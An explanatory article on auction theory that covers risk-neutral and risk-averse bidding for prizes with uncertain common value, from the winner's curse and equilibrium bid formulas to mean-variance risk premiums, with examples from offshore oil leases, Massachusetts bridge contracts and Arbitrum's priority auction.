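# Risk-neutral and risk-averse bidding in first-price and priority auctions when the prize has an uncertain common value

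## What is an uncertain common value, and how does a risk-neutral bidder bid for it?

A prize has an uncertain common value if it would be worth the same to whichever bidder wins it, but no bidder knows that worth when bidding. Drilling rights and government debt are standard examples, and a building contract is another if the job would cost any builder about the same. Economists have studied auctions for such prizes since the late 1960s, mostly assuming that bidders are risk-neutral, which means that they value a gamble at its average payoff, however widely the payoff can vary. A risk-averse bidder would accept a sure sum smaller than that average instead of the gamble. Estimating how much risk aversion changes the bids requires knowing what risk-neutral bidders would do.

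Oil drilling rights are the classic example of a prize with an uncertain common value. *A Theory of Auctions and Competitive Bidding* (Milgrom and Weber, 1982), on which most later work in this field builds, reports that a single sale of Gulf of Mexico drilling rights on 30 September 1980 covered 147 tracts and brought in $2.8 billion from American companies, including $165 million for the most expensive tract. A tract's value depends on how much oil lies under it, how good the oil is, how easily it can be extracted and what it will sell for. These are roughly the same for every company, but the companies' guesses differ because each has done its own geological tests.

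A much newer prize is a minute of faster trading on Arbitrum, a blockchain that processes transactions on behalf of the larger Ethereum network. Since April 2025 Arbitrum has auctioned, one minute at a time, a head start of 200 milliseconds over everyone else's transactions. The main buyers are trading firms. Prices on the blockchain's automated exchanges lag behind those on the large conventional exchanges, so when the market moves, the firm whose order arrives first can buy in one place and sell in the other at a profit. Bidding closes 15 seconds before the minute begins, and the profit depends on how far prices swing during it. Mamageishvili, Schlegel and Taslimi (2026), in *Just-in-Time Resale in an Ahead-of-Time Auction for Faster Execution*, point out that these opportunities are in principle open to every bidder, which gives the prize a clear common value. The value is not purely common,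 because a firm that already holds a position it wants to unwind, or that pays lower trading costs elsewhere, can get more out of the same minute.

Economists call a value private when a bidder could learn nothing about it from what the other bidders know. Rasmusen (2006), in *Auctions*, gives the example of antique chairs sold to people who will not resell them. If the buyers might resell the chairs, the value would not be purely private, because a chair's resale price depends on what the other bidders think of it. A value is common when it is the same for all bidders, and then any bidder would revise her estimate if she could see the others'. Most real prizes have both private and common elements. Economists represent a bidder's private information about the prize as a single number, called her signal, such as an oil company's estimate of the reserves or a trading firm's forecast of the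 next minute's profit.

### Auction rules and priority auctions

In a first-price auction, each bidder submits one sealed bid, and the highest bidder wins and pays what she bid. A second-price auction works the same way, except that the winner pays the second-highest bid. In a Dutch auction, the price falls until someone accepts it, so a bidder has to choose in advance the price she will accept, which is the same decision as choosing a first-price bid. In an English auction, the price rises until one bidder remains. This is equivalent to a second-price auction when there are two bidders, but not when there are three or more, because those who stay in can learn from the prices at which others drop out.

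In a second-price auction with private values, a bidder should bid exactly what the prize is worth to her, whatever the others do. Bidding less only risks losing the prize when she could have won it for less than its worth, and bidding more only risks winning it for more than its worth. This argument assumes that she knows what the prize is worth. She does not know this for an oil tract or a minute of trading, so even her second-price bid depends on what she thinks her rivals' bids would reveal about its value.

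A priority auction sells an earlier place in the order in which a blockchain executes transactions. On most blockchains of Arbitrum's type, each transaction carries a fee, and transactions that offer more per unit of computation go first, so traders who want the same opportunity bid against each other through their fees. On Ethereum, specialised firms called block builders bid for the right to decide what the next block of transactions contains. Both are just-in-time auctions, in which bids can arrive until just before the order becomes final. An ahead-of-time auction, such as Arbitrum's, sells priority for a future interval, so bidders must forecast what it will be worth. Traders generally pay the fee they offer, so fee bidding is close to a first-price auction. Arbitrum's auction uses the second-price rule, with a minimum price. It provides the best data on priority bidding, so the theory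 of second-price auctions matters as much here as the theory of first-price auctions.

### The winner's curse

Suppose four companies make unbiased estimates of a tract's value, each equally likely to fall anywhere within $50 million of the truth. The highest estimate exceeds the truth by $30 million on average, and the company that made it is the one likely to bid most. With ten companies, the average excess is $41 million. A company that bid its estimate would therefore tend to win the tracts it had overestimated. The winner's curse is the loss that comes from failing to see that winning implies the other bidders had lower estimates.

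Capen, Clapp and Campbell, three employees of the oil company Arco, brought the idea to wide notice in 1971, when they argued that it explained the poor returns on offshore leases in the 1960s. According to Rasmusen, Arco's executives had already realised that they were bidding too high, but didn't know whether to cut the geological estimates, raise the discount rate or do something else. The company then kept the answer to itself for some years. Bids in that period varied widely. For one tract off Texas in 1968, the highest of twelve bids was more than a hundred times the lowest. A wide spread doesn't prove that companies bid wrongly, since companies with very different estimates will bid very differently even if each makes the right correction. Later studies of profits found that returns on offshore drilling were not abnormally low.

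A losing bidder pays nothing, so a bid matters only if it wins, and a bidder should estimate the prize's value as if she already knew she had won. She should therefore use the average value given that her own signal is x and every rival's signal is lower than x. This is less than the average value given x alone. A bidder who uses the lower figure may still overestimate a particular tract, but she does not overpay on average.

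How much lower to bid depends on how the rivals bid, and they face the same problem. In 1969, Robert Wilson first solved for bids that are each optimal given the others. Paul Milgrom and Robert Weber gave the general solution in 1982.

### Equilibrium bids under risk neutrality

The definition of risk neutrality in the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Improvements to Auction Theory and Inventions of New Auction Formats* (2020), the scientific background to that prize, is that a bidder's valuation of any lottery equals its expected payoff. If the prize turns out to be worth V and she pays b, her payoff is V − b, and she chooses the bid that makes its average as large as possible. (In finance "risk-neutral pricing" is a technique for valuing contracts, and does not require traders to be like this.)

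In a symmetric equilibrium, every bidder uses the same rule b(x) to turn a signal x into a bid, and no bidder can gain by departing from it while the others follow it. Milgrom and Weber look for such rules among bidders who differ only in their signals. Their main assumption is that the signals and the prize's value are affiliated, a strong form of positive correlation. Roughly, a high signal for one bidder makes high signals for the others and a high value for the prize more likely. Independent signals also meet the condition.

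Let Y be the highest signal among a bidder's rivals, and let v(x, y) be the average worth of the prize to her when her own signal is x and Y equals y. In a second-price auction the equilibrium bid is

b(x) = v(x, x),

which is the average worth of the prize on the supposition that the strongest rival has exactly the same signal as she does.

If everyone else follows the rule, a bidder with signal x cannot gain by bidding slightly more or slightly less. Bidding slightly more changes the outcome only when the strongest rival's signal, a, is slightly above x. She would then win and pay the rival's bid, v(a, a), for a prize worth v(x, a) on average, which is less because her signal is lower than a. Bidding slightly less changes the outcome only when a is slightly below x. She would then lose a prize worth v(x, a) on average that she could have bought for the lower price v(a, a). She bases her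 bid on a tie, even though she does not expect one, because a tie is the point at which winning stops being worth the price.

In a first-price auction she pays her own bid, so bidding v(x, x) would leave her with nothing to gain, and she has to bid less to make a profit. Suppose she raises her bid by a small amount d. She pays d more whenever she would have won anyway, which happens with probability F(x | x), the chance that the strongest rival's signal lies below x given that hers is x. In return she overtakes rivals whose signals lie just above hers. They occupy a strip of signals of width d/b′(x), where b′ is the slope of the bidding rule, and the likelihood of finding the strongest rival there is f(x | x) times that width, f being the density that goes with F. Each such win brings v(x, x) − b(x). At the best bid the gain and the cost are equal, which gives the differential equation

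b′(x) = [v(x, x) − b(x)] · f(x | x) / F(x | x).

One more condition fixes the solution. A bidder with the lowest possible signal must bid exactly v at that signal: any more and she would lose money when she won, any less and a tiny increase would give her a profit. The solution is the tie value less an amount for profit:

b(x) = v(x, x) − ∫ L(a | x) dv(a, a), with L(a | x) = exp( −∫ₐˣ f(s | s)/F(s | s) ds ),

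where the first integral runs over all signals a from the lowest up to x. L lies between 0 and 1 and is smaller the more likely it is that rivals stand close behind. Fierce competition therefore shrinks the profit margin but does nothing to remove the allowance for the winner's curse, which is already inside v.

Suppose the four oil companies have no prior idea of the tract's value beyond their estimates. When a company imagines that its estimate ties with one other for the highest, there are three distinct estimates, and the highest of three exceeds the true value by $25 million on average. Under the second-price rule, each company therefore bids its estimate less $25 million. Under the first-price rule, the formula gives the estimate less $50 million, of which $25 million is for the winner's curse and $25 million is for profit.

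In this case the second-price auction earns the seller more than the first-price auction. The second-highest of the four estimates averages $10 million above the tract's true value, so the second-price auction sells the tract for $15 million less than it is worth on average, compared with $20 million less in the first-price auction. Rasmusen puts the average shortfall at $10 million in an English auction where everyone sees who drops out. Milgrom and Weber proved that, for risk-neutral bidders with affiliated signals, the English auction earns at least as much on average as the second-price auction, which earns at least as much as the first-price auction. The price depends on the runner-up's signal in the second-price auction but only on the winner's own signal in the first-price auction. A bidder with a higher signal tends to face rivals with higher signals, so in the second-price auction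 the price she expects to pay rises more steeply with her own estimate, which leaves her less profit. When signals are independent, her rivals' signals do not tend to rise with hers, and the difference in revenue disappears.

### An example with two bidders

Most of what risk aversion does to bids can be worked out in a small case. Two bidders have signals x₁ and x₂, independent of each other and each equally likely to be any number between 0 and 1. The prize is worth

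x₁ + x₂ + noise,

where the noise has mean zero whatever the signals are, and neither bidder learns anything about it until after the auction. Without the noise this is the "wallet game", in which each player knows how much is in her own wallet and they bid for the contents of both. Set the noise aside for the moment.

A bidder with signal x who ignores what winning implies expects the other signal to be 1/2 on average, so her naive estimate of the prize's value is x + 1/2. If the bidder with the higher signal always wins, as in a symmetric equilibrium, a winner with signal x has beaten a signal between 0 and x, which averages x/2. Her prize is therefore worth 3x/2 on average, which is below the naive estimate for every x under 1.

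In a second-price auction, the tie rule means that a bidder with signal x bids 2x, because the prize is worth 2x if the rival's signal is also x. Levin and Kagel (2003), in *Almost Common Values Auctions Revisited*, note that neither bidder regrets their bid afterwards. The winner, with signal H, pays 2L for a prize worth H + L and makes H − L. The loser, with signal L, could only have won by paying 2H, and would have lost H − L.

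In the first-price auction, F(x | x) = x and f(x | x) = 1, so the differential equation becomes b′(x) = [2x − b(x)]/x with b(0) = 0. Its solution is b(x) = x. To check this, if the rival bids her own signal, a bid of b wins with probability b, and when it wins, the rival's signal averages b/2. The expected profit is b · (x + b/2 − b) = b · (x − b/2), which is largest at b = x. Holt and Sherman (2000), in *Risk Aversion and the Winner's Curse*, use this argument for a prize worth the average of the two signals instead of their sum, and get a bid of half the signal because the prize is worth half as much.

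| Signal x | Naive estimate, x + 1/2 | Average worth if she wins, 3x/2 | Second-price bid, 2x | First-price bid, x |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.75 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| 0.8 | 1.3 | 1.2 | 1.6 | 0.8 |

In the bottom row, a bidder with signal 0.8 bids 1.6 in the second-price auction, which is more than both the naive estimate and the prize's average value when she wins. But she will hardly ever pay 1.6. When she wins, she pays twice her rival's signal, so the price is near 1.6 only if her rival's signal is near 0.8, in which case the prize is worth about 1.6. Second-price bids are therefore poor evidence of what bidders expect the prize to be worth, and a bid above any sensible forecast need not mean that the bidder is reckless.

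Expected revenue is 2/3 in both auctions. In the first-price auction the seller receives the higher of the two signals, which averages 2/3. In the second-price auction the seller receives twice the lower signal, and the lower signal averages 1/3. The prize is worth 1 on average, so each bidder's expected profit is 1/6. The bidders profit because their signals are private. If both saw both signals, each would bid x₁ + x₂ and the seller would receive the prize's full value. Milgrom and Weber make the more general point that a bidder's profit in such an auction depends more on how private her information is than on how accurate it is.

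Naive bidders do worse. Turocy and Cason (2015), in *Bidding in first-price and second-price interdependent-values auctions*, study the same game at half the scale and model a naive bidder as one who uses the rival's average signal, ignoring what winning implies about it. On the scale used here, two such bidders bid x + 1/2 in a second-price auction and x/2 + 1/2 in a first-price one. Under both rules, a winner with signal x pays x/2 + 1/2 on average for a prize worth 3x/2 on average, and so loses money on average whenever x is below 1/2. Revenue rises to 5/6 and the bidders' joint profit halves. In the first-price auction, naivety raises every bid except the very highest. In the second-price auction, where the equilibrium bid is 2x, it raises bids for signals below 1/2 and lowers them for signals above 1/2.

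The same experiment paper varies how much a bidder's own signal counts toward the prize's value to her, from a private value of 2x at one extreme to the common value x₁ + x₂ at the other. The equilibrium bids are 2x and x for every weighting, because two tied signals give a value of 2x however the weight is divided between them. An observer with a complete record of risk-neutral equilibrium bids from this family of auctions therefore could not tell from the bids whether the value was private or common.

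Real auctions usually have a reserve price, the least the seller will accept. In a common-value auction, the reserve leaves a gap in the bids. Suppose the reserve in the second-price version is 0.3. A bidder should enter only if the prize is worth at least 0.3 to her when her rival stays out. A rival who stays out has a signal below the entry point, so the lowest signal x that justifies entering satisfies 3x/2 = 0.3, which gives x = 0.2. A bidder with that signal bids 2x, or 0.4, so nobody bids between 0.3 and 0.4, even though the bidders are risk-neutral.

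Some assumptions behind these rules are fragile, including symmetry. The second-price version of the two-bidder game has many other equilibria, including ones in which one player bids very aggressively and the other hardly competes. If one bidder bids 5x, for instance, the other's best reply is to bid 1.25x, and 5x is the best reply to that. The aggressive bidder wins seven times in eight, and revenue falls from 0.67 to 0.57. Levin and Kagel describe the equilibrium when one bidder values the prize slightly more than the other. She wins every time, the rival bids only x, and revenue drops to 1/2 however small her advantage. A small advantage has a less drastic effect in the first-price auction, and adding a third bidder removes the effect in the second-price auction. The two-bidder case is relevant to Arbitrum, where two firms won the vast majority of the minutes until early 2026.

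The rising rule also assumes that everyone knows how many rivals there are. Lauermann and Speit (2023), in *Bidding in Common-Value Auctions with an Unknown Number of Competitors*, show that without this assumption the rule can fail in a first-price auction. Winning with a very low bid suggests that there were few rivals, and beating few rivals is less bad news about the prize's value than beating many. This creates what they call a "winner's blessing" at low bids instead of the curse, and bidders with different low signals may submit the same bid.

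We can now add the noise back as a coin toss that adds 5 to the prize's value or subtracts 5. This is much larger than the signals, which together never exceed 2. A risk-neutral bidder cares only about the average value of the prize given what she knows or would learn by winning. The coin averages zero whatever the signals are, so v(x, y) is still x + y. The second-price bid remains 2x, the first-price bid x, the naive estimate x + 1/2 and revenue 2/3, and the same would be true if the coin added or subtracted 500. The seller would not gain by tossing the coin before the auction and announcing the result, because every bid would move up or down by 5 (if the rules allow bids below zero) and the average price would not change. The coin does matter to a risk-averse bidder, because its certainty equivalent, the sure sum she would accept in its place, is below zero.

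## How much less is an uncertain prize worth to a risk-averse bidder?

Economists model a bidder's attitude to risk with a utility function u, which assigns a number to every amount of money she might end up with. She chooses the gamble with the highest average utility. If u is a straight line, this is also the gamble with the highest average payoff, and she is risk-neutral. If u is concave, each extra dollar adds less utility than the one before, and she is risk-averse. A coin toss that adds 5 to a prize or subtracts 5 then makes the prize worth less to her, because losing 5 lowers her utility more than winning 5 raises it.

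A bidder's certainty equivalent for a gamble is the sure sum that gives her the same utility as the gamble does on average, and her risk premium is the gamble's average payoff minus that sum. Suppose a prize pays 20 or 0 with equal chances, and a bidder's utility is the logarithm of her total wealth. If she already has 100, winning the prize leaves her with 120 or 100. The average of the two logarithms is the logarithm of 109.54, so the prize is worth 9.54 to her and her risk premium is 0.46. The premium would be 1.72 if she had only 20, and 0.05 if she had 1,000.

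The usual measure of her risk aversion at wealth w is

r(w) = −u″(w) / u′(w).

The Arrow-Pratt measure of risk aversion is r(w) = −u″(w)/u′(w), where w is wealth and u is the bidder's utility function. The second derivative u″ describes how sharply the utility curve bends. Dividing by the slope u′ removes the arbitrary scale of utility, since doubling every utility number would change none of the bidder's choices. Under constant absolute risk aversion (CARA), r equals a constant ρ at every level of wealth, and the utility function is 1 − exp(−ρw) or a rescaled version of it. Under decreasing absolute risk aversion (DARA), r falls as wealth rises. Constant relative risk aversion (CRRA) is the special case of DARA in which r(w) = c/w for some fixed c, and c = 1 gives logarithmic utility. Zeckhauser and Keeler (1970), in *Another Type of Risk Aversion*, restate Pratt's result that the risk premium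 for a given lottery falls with wealth if r does.

DARA is more realistic, because a rich person usually worries less about a given gamble than a poor one does. CARA is more convenient, because a sure payment of b lowers a CARA bidder's certainty equivalent by exactly b, whatever her wealth. The most she would pay for a prize is therefore its certainty equivalent. By contrast, the bidder with logarithmic utility and wealth of 20 would value the prize at 8.28 as a gift but pay at most 7.64 for it, because paying makes her poorer and so more risk-averse.

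Eső and White (2001) show in *Precautionary Bidding in Auctions* that when the prize becomes riskier, CARA bidders cut their bids by exactly the risk premium, while DARA bidders cut them by more. Pease and Whitmeyer (2026) show in *On Risk Aversion in Auctions* that risk aversion can also raise a bid, because it favours the safer bid, which is sometimes the higher one.

### Mean minus variance

For small risks, the risk premium is about half the Arrow-Pratt measure times the variance. This result comes from Pratt (1992), in *Risk Aversion in the Small and in the Large*, a reprint of a 1964 paper. Let X be the bidder's final wealth, with mean m and variance σ². Near m, her utility is approximately

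u(X) ≈ u(m) + u′(m)(X − m) + ½u″(m)(X − m)².

The middle term averages zero, so her average utility is about u(m) + ½u″(m)σ². A sure sum of m − π, where π is the risk premium, gives her utility of about u(m) − u′(m)π. The two are equal when π = ½r(m)σ². Writing ρ for r(m), this gives the mean-variance formula:

certainty equivalent ≈ mean − (ρ/2) × variance.

The formula is exact if the bidder has CARA utility and the payoff X is normally distributed. The average of exp(−ρX) is then exp(−ρm + ρ²σ²/2), the same value that a sure payoff of m − ρσ²/2 gives.

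The size of ρ depends on the unit of money, so 0.02 per dollar describes the same risk aversion as 20 per thousand dollars. A CARA bidder with ρ = 0.02 per dollar is almost indifferent between accepting and refusing an even chance of winning $50 or losing $25. With ρ = 0.2, the same is true for an even chance of winning $5 or losing $2.50.

Bolotnyy and Vasserman (2019), in *Scaling Auctions as Insurance*, apply the formula to bridge repairs in Massachusetts. Contractors bid a price for each unit of material. The state ranks the bids using its own quantity estimates but pays for the quantities actually used. In their worked example, a contractor with ρ = 0.05 expects to need more concrete and fewer traffic cones than the state does. If she bids a total of $500 by charging cost for the concrete and $1 above cost for the cones, she expects a profit of $16, with a certainty equivalent of $15.98.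 Her best way to reach the same total is to charge $36 above cost for the concrete and $17 below cost for the cones. This raises her expected profit to $159, but the risk reduces its value to her by $71, to $88. She doesn't raise the concrete price further because the risk term grows with the square of the markup.

Ko and Park (2025), in *Impact of Volatility on Time-Based Transaction Ordering Policies*, assume that the firms bidding for Arbitrum's one-minute head starts value each minute by the same formula, each with its own ρ and its own forecast of the profit and its variance. They test this by regressing bids on a measure of the forecast variance. Quantities of concrete are roughly normally distributed, but profits from a minute of fast trading are not, so the formula can be very inaccurate for them.

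### Where the formula breaks down

The prize that pays 20 or 0 has a mean of 10 and a variance of 100. With ρ = 0.02, the formula gives 10 − 0.01 × 100 = 9.00, and the exact CARA calculation, −(1/ρ) ln(½ + ½e^(−20ρ)), gives 9.01. With ρ = 0.2, the formula gives 10 − 0.1 × 100 = 0, while the exact answer is 3.37. The formula is clearly wrong here, because the prize pays 20 half the time and never loses money. With any higher ρ, the formula gives a negative value.

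The formula can assign a lower value to a better prize, because variance counts outcomes above the mean as heavily as outcomes below it. With ρ = 0.2, the formula values an even chance of X or 0 at X/2 − X²/40. A larger X can only be better for the bidder, but this value peaks at 2.5 when X is 10, then falls to 0 when X is 20 and to −7.5 when X is 30.

Maccheroni, Marinacci and colleagues (2004), in *Portfolio Selection with Monotone Mean-Variance Preferences*, show that the formula never ranks a smaller prize above a larger one as long as no payoff exceeds the mean by more than 1/ρ. The payoff of 20 exceeds the mean by 10, which is within the limit of 50 for ρ = 0.02 but outside the limit of 5 for ρ = 0.2. They propose capping the payoffs at the highest level that meets this condition, then applying the formula. For ρ = 0.2 the cap is 10 and the prize is worth 2.5, which is more sensible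 than 0 but still below the CARA value.

Variance also doesn't distinguish a prize with a small chance of a large gain from one with a small chance of a large loss. All the prizes in this table have a mean of 10 and a variance of 100, so the formula gives each a value of 9.00 when ρ = 0.02 and 0 when ρ = 0.2.

| Prize | Exact CARA value, ρ = 0.02 | Exact CARA value, ρ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Normal distribution | 9.00 | 0 |
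| Even chance of 20 or 0 | 9.01 | 3.37 |
| 1 in 10 chance of 40, otherwise 6.67 | 9.16 | 7.19 |
| 1 in 10 chance of losing 20, otherwise 13.33 | 8.81 | −8.54 |

For a CARA bidder, the next term after the variance is +ρ²/6 times the average cube of the deviation from the mean, which is positive when the largest surprises are mostly gains. A minute of faster trading is probably most like the prize with a 1 in 10 chance of 40. Ko and Park explain that the profit is roughly proportional to the square of the price's volatility, so most minutes bring in little and a few bring in a lot. A formula that stops at the variance overstates the risk premium for such a prize, slightly if the firm is mildly risk-averse and by a lot if it is very risk-averse.

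Markowitz (2012), in *Topics in Applied Investment Management*, defends the formula as an approximation with evidence from real investments. For logarithmic utility, the formula's correlation with true average utility was 0.997 across the annual returns of 149 investment companies and 0.880 across those of 97 individual stocks. For the stocks, it rose to 0.995 with monthly returns. So the formula works well when outcomes are not too spread out, even if they aren't normally distributed. A single auction prize is more like a single stock than a diversified fund, but it may also be a small part of the bidder's wealth, which makes the approximation more accurate.

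The exact CARA answer can also be questioned. Markowitz points out that a strongly risk-averse investor with this kind of utility would prefer a certain return of 10% to an even chance of nothing or a blank cheque. In the example with ρ = 0.2, an even chance of nothing or any sum, however large, is worth at most 3.47. Few people have such preferences, so ρ = 0.2 poorly describes a bidder for whom 20 is a modest sum.

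### Which variance?

The variance in the formula is the forecast variance, meaning the variance of the prize's worth given what the bidder knows. It includes her uncertainty about her own model. Markowitz splits it into the average of the variances under each hypothesis she considers possible, plus the variance of the mean across those hypotheses. Suppose a trading firm thinks the next minute is equally likely to be quiet, with an average profit of 5, or busy, with an average profit of 15, and that the variance is 10 in both cases. Its forecast variance is 10 + 25 = 35.

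The forecast variance is different from the spread of estimates across bidders. Buyers of antique chairs for their own use can each know exactly what the chairs are worth to them, so that the forecast variance is zero, and still differ widely in their estimates. If every oil company relied on the same public forecast of the oil price, their estimates would agree no matter how wrong the forecast was.

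The variance also changes when a bidder takes into account that she has won. For the four oil companies whose estimates fall within $50 million of a tract's value, winning lowers the tract's expected value by $30 million and narrows the range of likely values. The next table gives the three variances, in squared millions of dollars, first with geological errors alone and then with an uncertain oil price that adds an independent standard deviation of $40 million to the tract's value.

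| | Geological errors only | With an uncertain oil price |
|---|---|---|
| Spread of estimates across companies | 833 | 833 |
| Forecast variance for one company | 833 | 2,433 |
| Variance once it knows it has won | 267 | 1,867 |

With geological errors alone and ρ = 0.02 per million dollars, the formula gives a risk premium of $8.3 million before the company considers what winning implies about the prize's value, and $2.7 million afterwards.

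Only a risk-averse bidder subtracts anything for variance itself, but a risk-neutral bidder may still bid less when estimates are less accurate. If the geological errors doubled to as much as $100 million, a risk-neutral company in the second-price auction would bid $50 million below its estimate instead of $25 million, because the winner's curse would be twice as large. Eső and White therefore distinguish the risk in what other bidders know from pure ex post risk, which no bidder can learn about before the auction ends. Lower bids for tracts with more pure ex post risk and the same average value are much better evidence of risk aversion than lower bids for tracts that are hard to assess, which risk-neutral bidders may also make.

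### Risk-neutral pricing in finance

The "risk-neutral" value that a financial analyst calculates can differ from what a risk-neutral bidder would pay. Suppose a contract pays $100 if the stock market crashes this year, and the true chance of a crash is 5%. Investors pay $8 for the contract because they would be short of money in a crash. Ignoring interest, an analyst would calculate a risk-neutral crash probability of 8% and a risk-neutral value of $8, but a risk-neutral bidder would pay only $5.

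A prize's value to a risk-neutral bidder can differ from the "risk-neutral" value that analysts calculate from option prices. This matters for priority auctions because Ko and Park compare a minute of faster trading to a variance swap, a contract that pays more the more an asset's price fluctuates, and analysts value these swaps from option prices. In the US stock market, those prices have on average implied more fluctuation than actually followed, since investors will pay extra for something that gains value in a crash. A risk-neutral bidder would therefore bid less than the "risk-neutral" value for such a payoff. A risk discount measured from option prices could thus appear even if no bidder was risk-averse.

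### Would a firm be risk-averse?

Many of the bidders in these auctions are companies, and a company's shareholders can spread their money over many other companies. Shareholders would usually want the company to maximise its average profit and ignore risks specific to one prize, but there are several reasons it might not.

Froot, Scharfstein and Stein (1993), in *Risk Management*, argue that firms should reduce risk when raising money from outside costs more than using their own. A firm that loses its cash must turn down good investments or pay heavily to finance them, so losing a dollar hurts it more than gaining a dollar helps. Large losses can also frighten off lenders and customers, or end in bankruptcy. But the owners of a nearly bankrupt firm may welcome a gamble, because its losses would fall on creditors. The incentives of the people who choose the bids matter too. A trader who might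 lose her job after a bad month has reason to be more cautious than the shareholders would like, though a large bonus for a good month could make her less cautious. The evidence on hedging does not fit the financing argument well. Small firms should find outside money the most expensive, and so have the most reason to hedge, but studies mostly find that they hedge less than large ones.

The main reply is that a firm that bids thousands of times can let the risks average out. But under the mean-variance formula with a fixed ρ, the discount per prize doesn't shrink, because the variances of independent prizes add up. A CARA bidder with ρ = 0.02 would value 1,000 independent prizes that each pay 20 or 0 with equal probability at about 9,007, and so would give up 993 of the average total of 10,000 to avoid the risk. Yet the standard deviation of the total is only 316, and the chance of getting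 less than 9,007 is below one in a thousand. No sensible firm would give up that much for certainty, which suggests that a firm in this position has a much smaller ρ. Matthew Rabin proved more generally in 2000 that, within expected-utility theory, more than slight risk aversion over modest stakes implies absurd caution over large ones.

Kirchkamp, Reiss and Sadrieh (2008), in *A pure variation of risk in first-price auctions*, calculate equilibrium bids for a very risk-averse bidder with CRRA utility who applies one bidding rule to many auctions at once. These bids approach the risk-neutral bids as the number of auctions grows. In their laboratory experiment, which used private values, the average bid for a prize worth 100 was 89.6 when only one auction out of 50 counted towards a participant's pay. When all 50 counted, it was 82.0, about halfway to the risk-neutral bid of 75.

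However, *Standard Risk Aversion* describes a broad class of DARA utility functions for which independent gambles that are each undesirable are always undesirable together. A firm with such preferences that would refuse one prize at a given price should also refuse a thousand independent prizes at that price, unless the purchases themselves change its wealth or its access to capital.

The amounts at stake in Arbitrum's auction are small. According to Ko and Park, it raised a little over 1,400 ether, the currency of Ethereum, between May and October 2025. That is about 0.005 ether for each of roughly 265,000 minutes, or between about $9 and $26 at the prices of the time. For a firm with $1 million of capital and logarithmic utility, a minute whose profit had a standard deviation of $100 would carry a risk premium of half a cent. Bridge contractors in Massachusetts have much more at stake.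 Bolotnyy and Vasserman describe them as mostly small, private, family-owned businesses, and the average project in their data was worth $2.7 million. Among the 24 firms that bid most often, the median firm won only ten projects between 1998 and 2015, so its risks had much less chance to average out. A family that owns one construction company also has not spread its money widely.

Averaging also requires the risks to be independent, and an error in a firm's forecasting model carries over from one minute to the next. Suppose each minute's profit has an independent random part with a standard deviation of $10, and the model is also wrong about the average profit per minute by a fixed amount with a standard deviation of $2. For one minute, the model error hardly matters. Over 1,000 minutes, the independent risks add up to a standard deviation of $316, while the model error contributes $2,000.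 A trading firm might reasonably ignore the variation in profit from single minutes and still bid less than its forecast because the forecast might be wrong.

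## Does risk aversion raise or lower a first-price bid?

Risk aversion has two opposing effects on a first-price bid. A risk-averse bidder dislikes the chance of losing an auction she could have won at a profit, and she can reduce that chance by bidding more. She also dislikes uncertainty about what the prize is worth, which makes her want to pay less for it. Economists first worked out why risk aversion raises bids, for bidders who know exactly what the prize is worth to them. Both effects are easiest to see with private values, where winning reveals nothing about the prize, while common values add the winner's curse.

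### Insurance against losing

Suppose a bidder knows that the prize is worth v to her. If she bids b and wins, she makes v − b, and if she loses she makes nothing, so her only uncertainty is whether she will win. Bidding more works like insurance, because it lowers her profit if she wins but makes losing less likely.

Her best bid balances the same cost and gain as a risk-neutral bidder's, except that she now counts both in utility. Let F(v) be the probability that the strongest rival's value is below v, let f be the density that goes with F, and suppose the bidders' values are independent. Let u be her utility from profit, with u(0) = 0. Each extra dollar she bids costs her about u′(v − b) of utility when she would have won anyway, and each extra win brings her u(v − b). The differential equation for her bid is therefore

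b′(v) = [f(v)/F(v)] · u(v − b(v)) / u′(v − b(v)).

For a risk-neutral bidder, u/u′ is the profit v − b. For a risk-averse bidder it is larger, because a concave utility curve is steeper on average between zero and the profit than at the profit. A bidder with logarithmic utility and wealth of 20 who stands to make 4 has a u/u′ of 24 × ln(24/20), or 4.38, so she competes like a risk-neutral bidder who stands to make 4.38.

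The same argument shows that if all the bidders become more risk-averse, they bid more at every value above the lowest. Replace u with φ(u), where φ is increasing and concave and φ(0) = 0. The ratio becomes φ(u)/φ′(u) divided by u′, which is at least u/u′ because φ is concave. Riley and Samuelson (1981), in *Optimal Auctions*, complete the proof by comparing the two bidding rules. Both start from the same bid at the lowest value. If they met again, the more risk-averse bidders' rule would be steeper there, so it can never fall below the other.

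Eső and White calculate the bids for two bidders whose values are equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1 and who have CRRA utility over their profit, with coefficient c between 0 and 1. A bidder with value v bids v/(2 − c), which is half her value if she is risk-neutral (c = 0), two-thirds of it if c is 0.5, and almost all of it if c is close to 1. Riley and Samuelson point out that extremely risk-averse bidders leave the seller little reason to set a high reserve price. With two risk-neutral bidders and the same range of values, a reserve of 0.5 raises average revenue from 0.33 to 0.42, even though the seller sometimes keeps the prize. If bidders bid nearly their full values, a reserve above the seller's own valuation does little except lose sales.

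A bidder who knows her value bids exactly that value in a second-price auction, however risk-averse she is, so risk aversion makes the first-price auction the more profitable of the two for the seller. Maskin and Riley (1984), in *Optimal Auctions with Risk Averse Buyers*, prove this for a wide class of preferences. Their main condition is that a bidder who values the prize more would demand more compensation for accepting a small chance of not getting it. A risk-averse seller prefers the first-price auction even more strongly.

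Economists have disagreed about why this happens. Barton (1983), in *A Note on the Equilibrium Auction for Contract Bidding*, restates a 1980 model by Charles Holt in which builders compete for a contract and the lowest price wins. Risk-averse builders ask for lower prices under sealed bidding, just as risk-averse buyers bid more. Holt argued that sealed bidding is riskier because no firm sees its rivals' bids. Barton objects that risk-averse people normally demand higher pay for bearing more risk, whereas these builders accept lower profits. He argues instead that a winner's own sealed bid fixes her profit, while under the second-price rule her profit depends on the runner-up's bid. In Holt's model, the sealed-bid profit equals the certainty equivalent of the uncertain second-price profit, so risk-averse builders give up some average profit for certainty.

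The same relation holds for buyers with CARA utility and independent private values. If T is the strongest rival's value, the solution of the differential equation is

exp(ρ b(v)) = the average of exp(ρT), given that T is below v.

Under the second-price rule, the winner would pay T. Her first-price bid is therefore the sure payment that she finds as bad as paying the uncertain T. The mean-variance formula puts this bid at about the average of T plus (ρ/2) times the variance of T. A risk-neutral bidder bids the average of T, so the variance term is the extra amount a risk-averse bidder pays to insure against losing.

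### Adding uncertainty about the prize

Now suppose the prize is worth v + z to the bidder, where v is her private value and z is zero-mean noise. She learns z only after the auction, so it is pure ex post risk. The noise might be the same for everyone, like a change in the oil price, or specific to each bidder, like an unforeseen cost.

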